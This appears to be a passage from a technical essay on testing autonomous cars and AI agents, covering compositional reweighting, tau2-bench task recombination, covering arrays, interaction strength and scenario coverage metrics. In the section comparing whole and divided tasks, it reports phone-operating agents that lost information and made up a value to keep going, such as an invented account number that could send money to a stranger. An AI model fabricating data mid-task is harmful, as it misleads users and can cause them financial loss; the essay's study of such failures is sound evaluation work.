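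Reweighting corrects for stored runs that cover the right starting conditions in the wrong proportions. Suppose half the stored intersection runs start at 8 m/s and half at 12 m/s, but 80% of cars leave the straight road at 12 m/s and the rest at 8 m/s. Each fast run then gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each slow run a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the car passes 90% of the slow runs and 70% of the fast ones, reweighting lowers the estimated pass rate from 80% to 74%.

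Both corrections appear in the main formula. Let a(q) be the probability that the rule is in state q when the car leaves the first stretch, and b(q′) the probability that it is in state q′ after the second:

b(q′) = Σ_q a(q) × (1/N) Σᵢ 1[run i takes the rule from q to q′] × o_q(xᵢ) / ι(xᵢ)

N is the number of stored runs on the second stretch, and xᵢ is the car's position, speed and heading at the start of run i. The bracket equals 1 if the run makes that change to the rule's state and 0 otherwise. The final fraction is the weight: o_q is the density of cars leaving the first stretch with the rule in state q, and ι is the density of starting states in the stored runs. Adding up b over every state that doesn't break the rule gives the pass rate. (The paper's printed version divides only by the number of runs that end in q′, but a probability needs all N runs in the divisor.)

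Real speeds and headings vary continuously, so Pomalapally and colleagues estimate the two densities by placing a small bell curve on each observed state and adding the curves. They average over the possibilities when a stretch of the route is picked at random or the order of the stretches is shuffled.

### How close the estimates came

The study used four kinds of stretch (a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve) in the MetaDrive driving simulator, with its built-in neural network as the driver. The researchers built seven routes from these stretches. Five were fixed sequences of two to five stretches, and two included a random choice or order.

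They checked each route against four specifications. One was 2-Stop, and another, Tollgate, forbids driving below a slow speed for more than three steps in a row. The other two require something to happen at some point: V-Shaped requires the car to go fast, slow and fast again, and Sustained requires a large steering input for three consecutive steps. They also ran each whole route 1,000 times to compare with the compositional method, which used 1,000 runs of each stretch and reused them for every route.

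Across the 28 pairs of route and specification, the two estimates differed by 0.039 on average, and 20 of the 28 pairs were within 0.05. These four examples cover the range:

| Route | Specification | Rate from whole runs | Rate from the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, intersection | 2-Stop | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Curve, intersection, straight, intersection, curve | Tollgate | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Curve, straight, intersection, straight | 2-Stop | 53.8% | 61.6% |
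| Straight, then the other three in random order | Sustained | 31.0% | 42.6% |

The last row has the largest error, 0.116. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute it to poor overlap, since cars in a full run enter a later stretch in states that the separate runs didn't represent well enough.

On the fixed sequences, the method also overestimated the car's safety in nine of its ten estimates for the two safety rules. In the third row, it predicted that the car would break the rule on 38% of whole runs, but the car broke it on 46%.

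This is good evidence that the method can estimate the rate of common failures, but it is very little evidence about rare ones. None of the four specifications concerns a collision, and the driver was not trained to satisfy them. The lowest failure rate for either safety rule was 2.0%, for Tollgate on a route with a random choice. The method estimated 4.2%, which is about two percentage points too high and about double the actual rate. An estimate with errors of that size could not be used to check for a crash that happens once in 10,000 trips.

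Reuse does save computing time. In 15 minutes, the method generated on average 14.6 times as many runs as the whole-route approach, mainly because one set of short runs serves every route. When both approaches had equal computing time for a single route, their estimates settled equally well. Reuse could therefore help a lot in testing hundreds of routes, but it has almost no benefit for just one.

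A more basic limit for recombined tests is that the method covers only stretches that follow one another. In the city example, the braking car, the cut-in and the pedestrian all come at once, so there is no handover between parts at which to reweight anything, and the tester has to run the combination.

### An agent's history is part of its state

The calculation assumes that the driver chooses its actions from the current state alone, and that the end states of one stretch overlap with the starting states of the next.

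The automaton tracks the history relevant to the rule, but the method doesn't record earlier events that still affect how the car drives. Suppose a driving system is going slowly because it saw a child walk behind a parked van ten seconds ago. A stored run that starts at the same speed beside the same van, but without the earlier sighting, doesn't show what this system would do. Weighting the stored runs also can't help if none of them start in the conditions the car arrives in. If cars leave the straight road at 15 m/s and every stored intersection run started below 12 m/s, there are no relevant runs to give more weight to.

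An AI agent violates the present-state assumption because its next action depends on the conversation so far. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, handles this by defining the state to include the databases and a log of every message and action. Under that definition, the agent's next action depends only on the present state, more or less by construction.

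But the second assumption then becomes almost impossible to meet. Two cars can easily leave a road at nearly the same speed and heading, but two long conversations are practically never the same. Pomalapally and colleagues warn that their density estimates can do badly when a state has many dimensions, and a 50-message conversation has a huge number. A tester can shorten the history to a few features, such as how often the agent has interrupted the user and whether the user has waived confirmation. This restores the overlap but assumes that nothing else in the conversation affects the agent. To check that assumption, the tester can take two conversations that share those features, continue both with the same request, and compare the agent's pass rates.

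Another option is to save the history itself. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that learn to operate a computer by working through long tasks one milestone at a time. Each time an attempt passes a milestone's check, the system saves the workspace and the agent's context, and the next attempt starts from exactly that state. However, results from that point on apply only to that history. A tester can't reuse them after a different first part, and such reuse was the main reason to test parts separately.

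To estimate whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, safety evaluators already divide the task into milestones, start the agent at each one and measure how often it passes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how much the conclusion depends on how the milestones connect. Suppose an agent fails all ten tries at each of four milestones. If every failure in real use sent it back to the beginning, these results would support a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent kept the milestones it had passed, the same results would support that claim for only 10 attempts.

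Even those figures depend on the assumption, which the milestone tests don't check, that the agent never does better in real use, after any history, than it did from the prepared states. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark et al. (2024) found that the milestone method underestimated agents' true success rates on many realistic tasks, which they attribute to the method's constraining assumptions. For example, an agent may reach the goal by a route that the milestones don't include.

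### Tasks assembled from subtasks

τ²-bench is a clear example of recombination for agents, although its authors wrote the pieces instead of mining them from logs. In its telecom section, a simulated customer has a phone problem. The agent can change settings on the company's side, but it has to talk the customer through anything on the phone itself.

Each atomic subtask contains one fault and three functions. The first creates the fault, for example by turning on airplane mode. The second lists the action that fixes it, and the third checks that the phone works afterwards. Barres and colleagues sorted the subtasks into 15 groups, putting mutually exclusive subtasks in the same group. The generator takes at most one subtask from each group and joins their functions. A program then confirms that the listed fixes solve the whole task and that the task stays unsolved if any are left out. This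 catches many of the contradictory and unsolvable tasks that recombination can produce.

The generator produced 2,285 tasks, and the team kept 114 (5%), spread across three types of problem and different numbers of subtasks. Each kept task has between two and nine subtasks, so the published suite can't show how an agent handles each fault alone.

In 2025 tests on telecom tasks, agents' success rates fell steadily as the tasks required more actions. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks overall and o4-mini solved 42%, but both came close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Talking to the customer was part of the difficulty. When the agents could operate the phone themselves, GPT-4.1's success rate rose by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25, but both still did worse on longer tasks.

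It is hard to say how much of this was due to length, because all ten tasks with eight or nine subtasks concern picture messages, which were already the most complicated type of problem. An agent that was bad only at fixing picture messages would also appear bad at long tasks.

Newer models score higher. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists two models at 99.1%, or about one failure in 114 tasks, so the best agents can now handle tasks that join up to nine familiar faults. Some of the gain may come from training on similar tasks, since the benchmark is public. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* release corrected tasks in the older sections, which makes scores from different versions harder to compare.

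Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, tested 11 model variants on newer banking tasks that require an agent to search a large collection of documents and act on what it finds. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 37.4% of tasks in a single run and 20.6% in all of four runs. If every task had a 37.4% chance of success in each run, the model would have solved only about 2% of them all four times. The actual figure is probably higher because some tasks are easy for the model and others are nearly impossible. Multiplying the average single-run rate would therefore badly underestimate how often the agent succeeds in every run.

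### The same work, whole or divided

A fall in success on longer tasks doesn't show what makes them difficult for the agent. A more direct test gives an agent the same work as one instruction and as separate instructions. Guo, Miao and colleagues (2025) did this with five smartphone-operating agents in *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System*, using some tasks with independent parts and others where one part needed information from an earlier one.

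| Agent | Independent parts, whole task | Independent parts, divided | Linked parts, whole task | Linked parts, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 55% | 70% | 60% | 93% |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 40% | 45% | 27% | 47% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 35% | 45% | 27% | 47% |
| OS-Atlas-7B-Pro | 5% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 10% | 45% | 13% | 80% |

Judging by the percentages, there were only 20 tasks with independent parts and 15 with linked parts, so one task moves a figure by 5 to 7 points. Still, dividing the work helped all five agents more when the parts were linked. When the researchers divided a task, they also carried information between its parts themselves. Agents working alone sometimes lost that information and made up a value so they could continue. UI-TARS often switched back and forth between two parts without finishing either. These agents date from 2025 or earlier, and the telecom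 scores suggest that current ones would do much better, so the pattern is more useful than the rates.

For a safety tester, the made-up value is the more worrying error, because an agent that invents an account number and continues can send money to a stranger, which is worse than the annoyance of a payment abandoned halfway. Testing the two halves of the task separately would not reveal the invented number if the tester always supplied the correct one to the second half.

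### Length or a particular combination

A longer task can fail more often simply because it has more parts that can fail. If an agent completes each part 95% of the time and the parts don't affect each other, it will complete a three-part task 86% of the time and an eight-part task 66% of the time.

Some measured declines are much steeper. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) describes web tasks built from three to eight familiar components, with 100 tasks of each size. Going from three components to eight reduced the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 85% to 19%, and that of GPT-4o-mini from 97% to 46%. If the success rate per component had stayed constant, the two models would have reached about 65% and 92% on the eight-component tasks. Each component therefore became harder as more were added, much as each instruction did in Harada and colleagues'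 experiments.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, finds the same pattern in long runs and suggests it occurs because agents rarely notice and undo early mistakes. That can't fully explain the pattern, because even if every mistake ruins the run, success falls at exactly the rate that multiplication predicts as long as the chance of a mistake stays constant. For success to fall faster, mistakes have to become more likely as the run goes on, perhaps because the agent has more text to keep track of.

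The decline could be much the same for any eight components, so it doesn't show that any particular combination is dangerous. To find a dangerous combination, the tester has to keep the number of components fixed and change which ones are used. In the payment example, the tester could replace the waiver, the matching names and the outdated account one at a time, each with a harmless message of the same length. If the pass rate rises from 70% back to about 95% each time, the three facts together are causing the extra failures. If it stays near 70% every time, the number of facts or the length of the conversation is the better explanation.

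Length effects and dangerous combinations need different fixes. A developer can often reduce a length effect by dividing the work or shortening the context, as Guo and colleagues did. A dangerous combination can occur in a conversation of only three messages, and it needs its own fix, such as a rule that permission to skip confirmation never covers a choice between two recipients.

The τ²-bench generator would suit this kind of comparison because it can make many tasks with the same number of subtasks. But Barres and colleagues report results by number of actions, number of subtasks, type of problem and type of customer, not by which subtasks occurred together. Harada and colleagues come closer by predicting from which instructions are present, but their prediction gives each instruction its own effect and has no term for pairs.

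A hundred runs of each version are plenty to confirm a large interaction, such as one that moves a rate from 70% to 95%. Rare failures require far more runs. To tell a failure rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1%, a tester needs more than 20,000 runs of each version. The number of combinations also matters. The 15 groups in τ²-bench form 455 triples, even before anyone chooses a subtask from each group, so a tester has to decide how large a combination is worth looking for.

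## Coverage of combinations and the number of factors a failure needs

A tester who can't run every full combination of events can still include every small combination in at least one test. That is enough if the fourth premise holds and the failures that matter need only a few factors at once. The relevant measure is a failure's interaction strength, the smallest number of factors whose joint values trigger it. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes. Its interaction strength is two, so any suite that includes every pair of settings will trigger the failure.

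### Counting combinations

Suppose a scenario has k factors with v values each. There are C(k, t) = k! / (t! (k − t)!) ways to choose t of the factors, and each choice has vᵗ combinations of values. The t-way coverage of a suite is the share of all these combinations that appear in at least one test:

t-way coverage = (different t-way combinations in the suite) / (C(k, t) × vᵗ)

A covering array brings this share to 100% with as few tests as the tester can manage. In the notation of *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017), a CA(N; t, k, v) is a table with N rows and k columns, where each row is a test and each column is a factor with v possible values. For any t columns, each of the vᵗ possible combinations of values appears in at least one row. The number t is the strength of the array.

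Here is an array of strength two for the city-street example, with four factors of three values each.

| Test | Lead car | Next lane | Pedestrian | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steady | No cut-in | None | Day |
| 2 | Steady | Distant cut-in | Waits on kerb | Night |
| 3 | Steady | Close cut-in | Steps off | Dusk |
| 4 | Brakes gently | No cut-in | Waits on kerb | Dusk |
| 5 | Brakes gently | Distant cut-in | Steps off | Day |
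| 6 | Brakes gently | Close cut-in | None | Night |
| 7 | Brakes hard | No cut-in | Steps off | Night |
| 8 | Brakes hard | Distant cut-in | None | Dusk |
| 9 | Brakes hard | Close cut-in | Waits on kerb | Day |

Four factors form six pairs of columns, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 54 in total. Each test contains six of them, one for each pair of columns. In any two columns, the nine rows have nine different combinations, so the nine tests contain all 54 exactly once. Testing every combination of all four factors would take 3⁴ = 81 tests.

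Suppose the car under test can track only two urgent hazards at a time, and ignores the pedestrian whenever the lead car brakes hard and another car cuts in close. Test 9 has the braking and the cut-in, but the pedestrian stays on the kerb. Test 7 has the braking and the pedestrian but no cut-in, and in test 3 the lead car never brakes. The suite covers every pair and the car passes all nine tests, but it would hit a pedestrian if all three events happened together.

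This failure has an interaction strength of three. The nine tests contain 36 of the 108 possible triples of values, so their 3-way coverage is 33%. An array of strength three for the same factors needs 27 tests, and one of them would include this triple.

### How large an array has to be

The savings grow with the number of factors. The ten factors of four values mentioned earlier have 1,048,576 full combinations, but only 45 × 16 = 720 value pairs and 120 × 64 = 7,680 value triples. Any three of the factors have 64 combinations, and each test can contain only one of them, so an array of strength three needs at least 64 tests. In general, an array of strength t needs at least vᵗ tests if every factor has v values, or the product of the t largest numbers of values if the factors differ. Most arrays need more than this minimum because some combinations have to repeat.

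A greedy algorithm can build an array one test at a time by always adding the test that covers the most missing combinations. On average, a randomly chosen test covers 1/64 of the missing triples, so the best available test must cover at least that share. After N tests, the number still missing is therefore at most

7,680 × (63/64)ᴺ

This falls below 1 at N = 569, so the algorithm needs no more than 569 tests. The same reasoning shows that the size of an array grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log k, so adding factors increases the number of tests much less than adding values or raising the strength. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, report that 20 factors with five values each need 444 tests to cover all triples and 3,019 to cover all combinations of four. With 30 factors, covering all combinations of four still takes only 3,749 tests.

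Those figures come from an algorithm called IPOG, which builds the array one factor at a time. It starts with every combination of values for the first t factors. For each new factor, it gives every existing test the value that covers the most missing combinations, then adds tests for any combinations still uncovered. IPOG covers the 7,680 triples above with 151 tests.

Kuhn, Lei and Kacker estimate that random testing would need about 914 tests to cover all the triples. That estimate is somewhat high, since a direct calculation gives an average of about 600, and 914 tests would be enough more than 99% of the time. The first 151 random tests cover about 91% of the triples, so most of the tests are needed to cover the remaining 9%.

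When a tester recombines a log, each factor can be the choice of a recorded instance. The 50 braking cars, 40 cut-ins and 30 pedestrians in the earlier example log form 4,700 pairs, and 2,000 tests are enough to cover every pair. But those tests include only 3.3% of the 60,000 three-event scenarios, so the tester saves a lot of work only if the interaction strength is two.

### Leaving out impossible combinations

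A tester can't just delete invalid tests from a finished array, because each of them also contains valid combinations. Suppose the road leaves no room for a close cut-in while the lead car brakes hard. Deleting test 9 removes that pair, but it also removes five valid pairs that no other test covers, including the pedestrian waiting in daylight. Restoring those five pairs takes two new tests, so the suite grows from nine to ten even though it has fewer pairs to cover.

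Generators therefore apply the constraints while they choose the tests. *ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that tests driving software and treats each choice of test as an optimization problem. The paper's simplified example has three types of weather, two types of road and three maneuvers, which form 21 pairs. A left turn on a straight road is impossible, which leaves 20. A solver searches for the permitted test that covers the most new pairs. After a first test in which a car drives straight along a straight road in sunshine, the solver picks a U-turn at a T-junction in the rain, which adds three new pairs.

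Some constraints follow from how the tester describes the scenario. *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests emergency braking in scenarios where the number of pedestrians varies. When a scenario has only one, a constraint requires every parameter of the second pedestrian to be blank.

Coverage counts only the combinations that the constraints permit. If a constraint is mistaken, like the earlier one that ruled out pedestrians on highways, a suite can reach 100% coverage and still omit real situations.

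### What the failure records show

The evidence for low interaction strength comes mainly from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose researchers began studying the causes of software failures in the 1990s. They found that most failures were caused by one or two factors, progressively fewer needed three or more, and none needed more than six. The table shows three sets of real failures and one set of artificial ones.

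| Software | Failures studied | Share that all pairs would trigger | Most factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA scientific database | 329 error reports from development | 93% | No more than 6 |
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | 97% | 4 |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | Bug reports on early releases | More than 70% | 6 |
| Module of the TCAS collision avoidance system | 41 versions with planted faults | 53% | No more than 5 |

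In the NASA database, a single factor was enough to trigger 67% of failures, two were enough for 93% and three for 98%. In the TCAS module, pairs of factors triggered just over half of the planted faults, but combinations of up to five factors triggered all of them. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker ran 17,000 tests on this module and used a formal model of it to calculate the correct output for each, and a large array of tests is of little use without some such way to check the results.

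Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also cite a study of the Remote Agent, an automated planner that NASA flew on its Deep Space 1 spacecraft. The planner is perhaps the closest of the older systems to an AI agent. Testing all pairs found more than 80% of two classes of bugs in the planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interface. The study didn't measure how many factors the other bugs needed.

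NIST's *Combinatorial testing* page, last updated in 2025, says that failures with more than six factors "have not been found since". On this basis, NIST describes testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", although its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds "within reason!" and acknowledges that nothing guarantees finding every defect.

The records include only failures that someone noticed and could explain, and collecting more records won't necessarily fix this. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 233 lacked enough information to count the factors, and complicated failures may well be overrepresented among those. A failure that needs particular values of eight factors, each with four possible values, occurs in one of 65,536 random combinations. Few developers would see it, and fewer still would identify all eight causes. The browser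 and server study may instead overstate the number of factors, because its researchers counted a condition as necessary when a bug report didn't make clear whether it was.

The count also depends on how the tester defines the factors. Suppose a car fails whenever the time to collision is below one second. The failure needs only one factor if time to collision is in the list, but three if the list instead contains the gap and the two cars' speeds. The limit of "no more than six factors" therefore depends on both the software and how people describe it.

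### Learned controllers and continuous values

A plausible explanation for low interaction strength in conventional software is that programmers write conditions such as "if altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2", and few conditions mention many variables. A neural network adds up many small influences instead of checking a list of written conditions, so a failure can depend on how many of those influences are present.

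A hypothetical pedestrian detector reports a person if its confidence is at least 0.5. In good conditions the confidence is 0.9. Darkness lowers it by 0.15, and rain, dark clothing and a partly blocked view each lower it by 0.1. Any three of these leave the confidence at 0.55 or more, but all four lower it to 0.45. The detector therefore passes every test of pairs and triples but misses the pedestrian when all four occur. If there were more influences and each had a smaller effect, a failure could easily need more than six of them.

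*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) shows how irregular such failures can be. The researchers' detector found both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When the car and trousers were both changed to white, it missed the car. With a different type of car and the same white colors, it found the car but missed the pedestrian. They conclude that the errors come from combinations and don't follow a simple rule, such as missing all white cars. This supports testing combinations, but it doesn't show how large the combinations have to be.

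NIST nevertheless applies its rule to self-driving cars. Its *Autonomous Systems* page, updated in June 2026, recommends testing all 5-way to 7-way combinations and describes one fatal crash as a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. The description is reasonable, but someone chose those factors after the crash, and another investigator might have added the car's speed. The same page calls the testing of systems with neural networks an unsolved problem. *TestifAI* (2026) treats low interaction strength as an assumption of combinatorial testing, and notes that existing combinatorial methods for deep learning are designed to produce varied inputs and don't model how interactions affect the network.

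Driving also involves continuous values, which a tester has to divide into ranges before building an array. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo call the result "pseudoexhaustive" because it assumes every value in a range gives the same outcome. Suppose the pedestrian can step off the kerb at any time up to four seconds after the cut-in. The tester divides this into four one-second ranges and tests the middle of each, at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. If the car fails only when the pedestrian steps off between 1.6 and 1.9 seconds, an array of any strength will miss the failure. Eight half-second ranges would include a test at 1.75 seconds and catch it, but dividing every factor that finely would raise the minimum size of a 3-way array from 64 tests to 512.

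### Order and timing

An ordinary covering array specifies which values occur together but not the order of events. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) notes that this approach assumes order has no effect on whether a test reveals a fault, which is often wrong for software that responds to events. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that combinatorial testing may work less well for software that depends on sequences, and mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complex series of events halted critical processes.

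In the payment example, the order changes what the user's words mean. If the agent shows the user two matching contacts and the user replies "stop asking me", the agent could take this as permission to choose. If the user wrote the same words before the search, they didn't know there would be a choice.

*Excess Coverage Arrays and Levenshtein's Conjecture* (2024) defines a sequence covering array as a set of orderings of all the events in which every ordered sequence of t different events appears in at least one ordering, possibly with other events in between. For pairs, two orderings are always enough, because the second can be the reverse of the first. For sequences of t events, at least t! orderings are needed, because any t events can occur in t! orders and each ordering contains only one of them.

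Take four events: the lead car brakes (B), another car cuts in (C), a pedestrian steps off the kerb (P) and the traffic light changes (L). They have 24 possible orders, and six of these cover every ordered triple:

- L, P, C, B
- B, P, C, L
- B, L, C, P
- C, P, B, L
- C, L, B, P
- P, L, B, C

Any three of the events appear here in all six possible orders. For example, B, C and P appear as PCB, BPC, BCP, CPB, CBP and PBC. Four events are a convenient case because six sequences, the minimum possible, are enough. Some versions of the method also let events repeat or be absent, which suits conversations better, since a user can waive confirmation twice or not at all.

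These arrays also rest on an assumption. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) explains that a test for "first this event, then that one" treats the order of everything before, between and after them as irrelevant. The order also doesn't determine the timing. A pedestrian who steps out half a second after the cut-in presents a different problem from one who does so five seconds after it, even though the order is the same. A tester can add the three intervals between the four events as factors with three values each. Nine tests cover every pair of values for any two intervals, so applying them to each of the six orders takes 54 tests.

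### ComOpT and Sim-ATAV

Li and colleagues used ComOpT on Apollo 6, a version of Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulated part of San Francisco. In the first of two stages, the tool generated 15 abstract scenarios, choosing each one to add as much pair coverage as possible. It turned each into three concrete scenarios, 45 in total, by finding a suitable place on the map and choosing values such as the amount of rain.

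In the second stage, ComOpT looked for more serious failures by adding vehicles. It recorded where Apollo drove in the first run, picked a point on that path and sent a new vehicle toward it. For example, if Apollo reached the point after 6 seconds and the new vehicle traveled at 10 m/s, the vehicle would start about 60 meters from the point. The tool then adjusted the distance so that the vehicle arrived slightly before Apollo.

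| Scenarios | Total | With any problem | With a collision or near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 45 | 39 | 5 |
| With added vehicles | 273 | 243 | 130 |

Apollo failed to make simple right turns because it didn't change lanes first. It also drove too close to other vehicles and ran red lights when it had room to stop. Some problems came from differences between the simulator's map and Apollo's. ComOpT placed first among more than 110 teams in a 2021 testing competition.

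These results show that the tool finds faults, but they are weak evidence for pair coverage. When 39 of 45 scenarios reveal a problem, almost any varied set would probably reveal problems too. Li and colleagues don't compare their 15 abstract scenarios with 15 random ones, and they don't report what share of all pairs the 15 covered. Most of the collisions and near-collisions appeared only after the tool began aiming vehicles at Apollo, and the researchers don't say how many Apollo could have avoided.

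Tuncali and colleagues' Sim-ATAV also combines an array with a search, but the search varies continuous values. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of a parked car. The researchers used 3-way coverage for the four factors they considered most important (the test car's speed and lane position, the pedestrian's speed and the parked car's model) and 2-way coverage for the others, which were mostly colors. This mixed-strength array had 195 tests.

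The car hit something in 67 of them. For each test that passed, the researchers calculated a margin based on the distance to the nearest object. They started from the tests with the smallest margins and used simulated annealing to look for collisions in similar tests. This method usually moves toward smaller margins but sometimes accepts a larger one to avoid getting stuck. With a limit of 300 further simulations, it found five more collisions. For a less strict requirement, which the car breaks only if it collides soon after a sensor error, the array produced 67 violations and the search added 12.

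The array therefore found most of the failures, although the search was harder because it started from tests that the car had passed. The test car could be traveling at 30 m/s with only 1.4 seconds until it reached the pedestrian. It covers 42 meters in that time but needs about 56 meters to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², so some of the 67 collisions may have been impossible to prevent by braking. The researchers had also built a simplified driving system for the study, so the failure rate is weak evidence about commercial cars.

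Newer tools still use pair coverage. *WM-Cov* (2026), which chooses tests in driving simulators, counts selected pairs of categories, such as interaction type and risk level, because failures often arise from context and behavior together. The number of combinations also grows when several self-driving cars meet. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies in which testing one car at a time missed critical behavior that emerged among several.

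### Arrays compared with random testing and search

Klück and colleagues make the most useful comparison with random testing. They tested two prototype emergency-braking systems in scenarios with up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. They compared a 2-way array with ten random suites and ten from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most dangerous tests found so far. They later added a much larger 3-way array. They distinguished five types of crash by what the car hit and how.

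| Method | Tests per suite | Crashes, system 1 | Crash types, system 1 | Crashes, system 2 | Crash types, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average) | 978 | 39 | 2 to 4 | 34 | 3 to 4 |
| Search (average) | about 970 | 198 | 2 to 5 | 397 | 3 to 4 |
| 2-way array | 978 | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| 3-way array | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |

On the first system, the 2-way array caused slightly fewer crashes than random testing on average. The search caused more than five times as many crashes as the 2-way array on both systems, but most were of types it had already found. The search's suites also had the lowest pair coverage, about 75%, compared with 80% for the random suites.

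On the first system, the 2-way array missed only one crash type, hitting the vehicle in front. The 3-way array found it, but the larger suite's size is enough to explain the difference, so this result doesn't show that the crash needs three factors. The crash occurred in only 2 of 21,418 tests, and at that rate a suite of 978 tests would find it less than one time in ten. One of the random suites also found it.

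The second system gives better evidence for arrays. The random and search suites ran about 19,200 tests in total, and none produced a frontal collision with the second pedestrian. The 2-way array produced one and the 3-way array produced 286. Suite size can't explain a gap that large. The constraints may have contributed, because the researchers drew random values and then discarded invalid tests, which changes the mix of remaining scenarios. Klück and colleagues cite earlier work in which combinatorial testing detected failures better than random testing in 98% of 1,683 cases with constraints.

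Even when a search is good at producing crashes, it doesn't always beat random testing at finding the different ways a crash can happen. Sorokin (2024) compared random testing with NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, on how well each covered the full range of inputs that cause failures. Making the algorithm's tests more varied improved its results, but it still didn't outperform random testing.

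### Direct measurements of interaction strength

At least one study has tried to measure interaction strength in driving. Klück, Wotawa and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing Experimental Results Obtained when Applying Search-based Testing*, analyzed crashes of two emergency-braking systems and found that at least four parameters had to interact to produce critical scenarios with high probability. That is more than pair testing assumes, though two factors might still cause a crash occasionally. Klück and colleagues' 2023 comparison still describes the strength needed for automated driving as an open question.

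There seems to be no published count of how many factors it takes to make a language model or AI agent fail. The closest work is *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which breaks a model's response into effects that depend on different numbers of input variables. Effects that involve many variables changed most when the prompt template changed slightly. This shows that such effects exist and are unstable, but not how often they cause failures.

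A tester could measure interaction strength for an agent by starting from a failed test and replacing one factor at a time, as in the payment example. If the agent still fails after a factor is replaced, that factor is unnecessary. The tester would then keep the remaining factors fixed and vary everything else to confirm that they are enough to cause the failure. Each version would need many runs, because an agent can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next.

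This randomness also weakens the guarantee of a covering array. If a pair of factors makes an agent fail in 30% of runs, a single run of a test containing that pair misses the failure 70% of the time. Nine runs reduce the chance of missing it to 4%. Running the nine-test array nine times takes 81 runs, the same number as running every combination of those four factors once. Running every combination still tests each pair nine times and also covers every triple. When a tester can run an agent repeatedly, it therefore makes more sense to change the other factors each time than to repeat identical tests, at least until a failure appears and needs confirming.

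## Other measures of coverage and what each one leaves out

A covering array can reach 100% because the tester wrote the list of factors and values it has to cover. Every coverage percentage is a share of some list, so a hazard missing from the list can't lower the score. The fifth premise, that coverage tracks hazards, therefore depends first on whether the list includes those hazards.

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, give the example of overtaking an unusually wide vehicle. A test suite can miss this situation while covering every requirement, if no requirement mentions it, or while running every line of code, if no part of the software was written to handle it. Requirements coverage was nonetheless the most common measure in the publications reviewed in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous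 Vehicles* (2021), where 12 of 26 used it.

Scenario-based testers can instead count kinds of scenario, ranges of parameters, the system's own responses or known types of failure.

### Scenario categories

Category coverage is the share of listed kinds of scenario that appear in a suite, or in the database behind it. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, refine this with tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". Their measure is

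coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

where N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C that have tag L, and the sum runs over every pair of tag and category. The tester chooses n, the number of examples wanted for each pair, and any examples beyond n don't count.

De Gelder and colleagues applied this to more than 200,000 scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Their 10 categories and 18 tags form 180 pairs. The rarest pair has 12 examples, so coverage is 100% when n is 10. Nine pairs have fewer than 100 examples and are 612 short in total, so for n = 100 their counts give

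coverage(100) = 1 − 612 / (100 × 180) = 96.6%

For n = 1,000 the figure is 88.2%. The absence of pedestrians never lowers the score, however large n is, because the recordings contain only cars and trucks and no tag covers pedestrians. De Gelder and colleagues say the tags should come from the system's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for. A developer of city cars would therefore need a different list of tags. Even a careful description of that domain can omit conditions the car will meet in use.

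They also measure the share of recorded moments to which at least one of the ten categories applied, which was about 75%. Adding an eleventh category, "no vehicle ahead", would raise this to 100%. But replacing all the categories with "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would also give 100%, even though those two describe almost nothing.

Knowing what the categories miss can be more useful than knowing the percentage they cover. Only one of the ten categories allows the main participant to stay behind the car throughout, so the scenarios could easily omit a tailgater that the drone filmed. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish such gaps from incomplete data. If a vehicle's path is missing from the recording, the categories can still cover everything that was recorded, and the score won't reflect the missing path.

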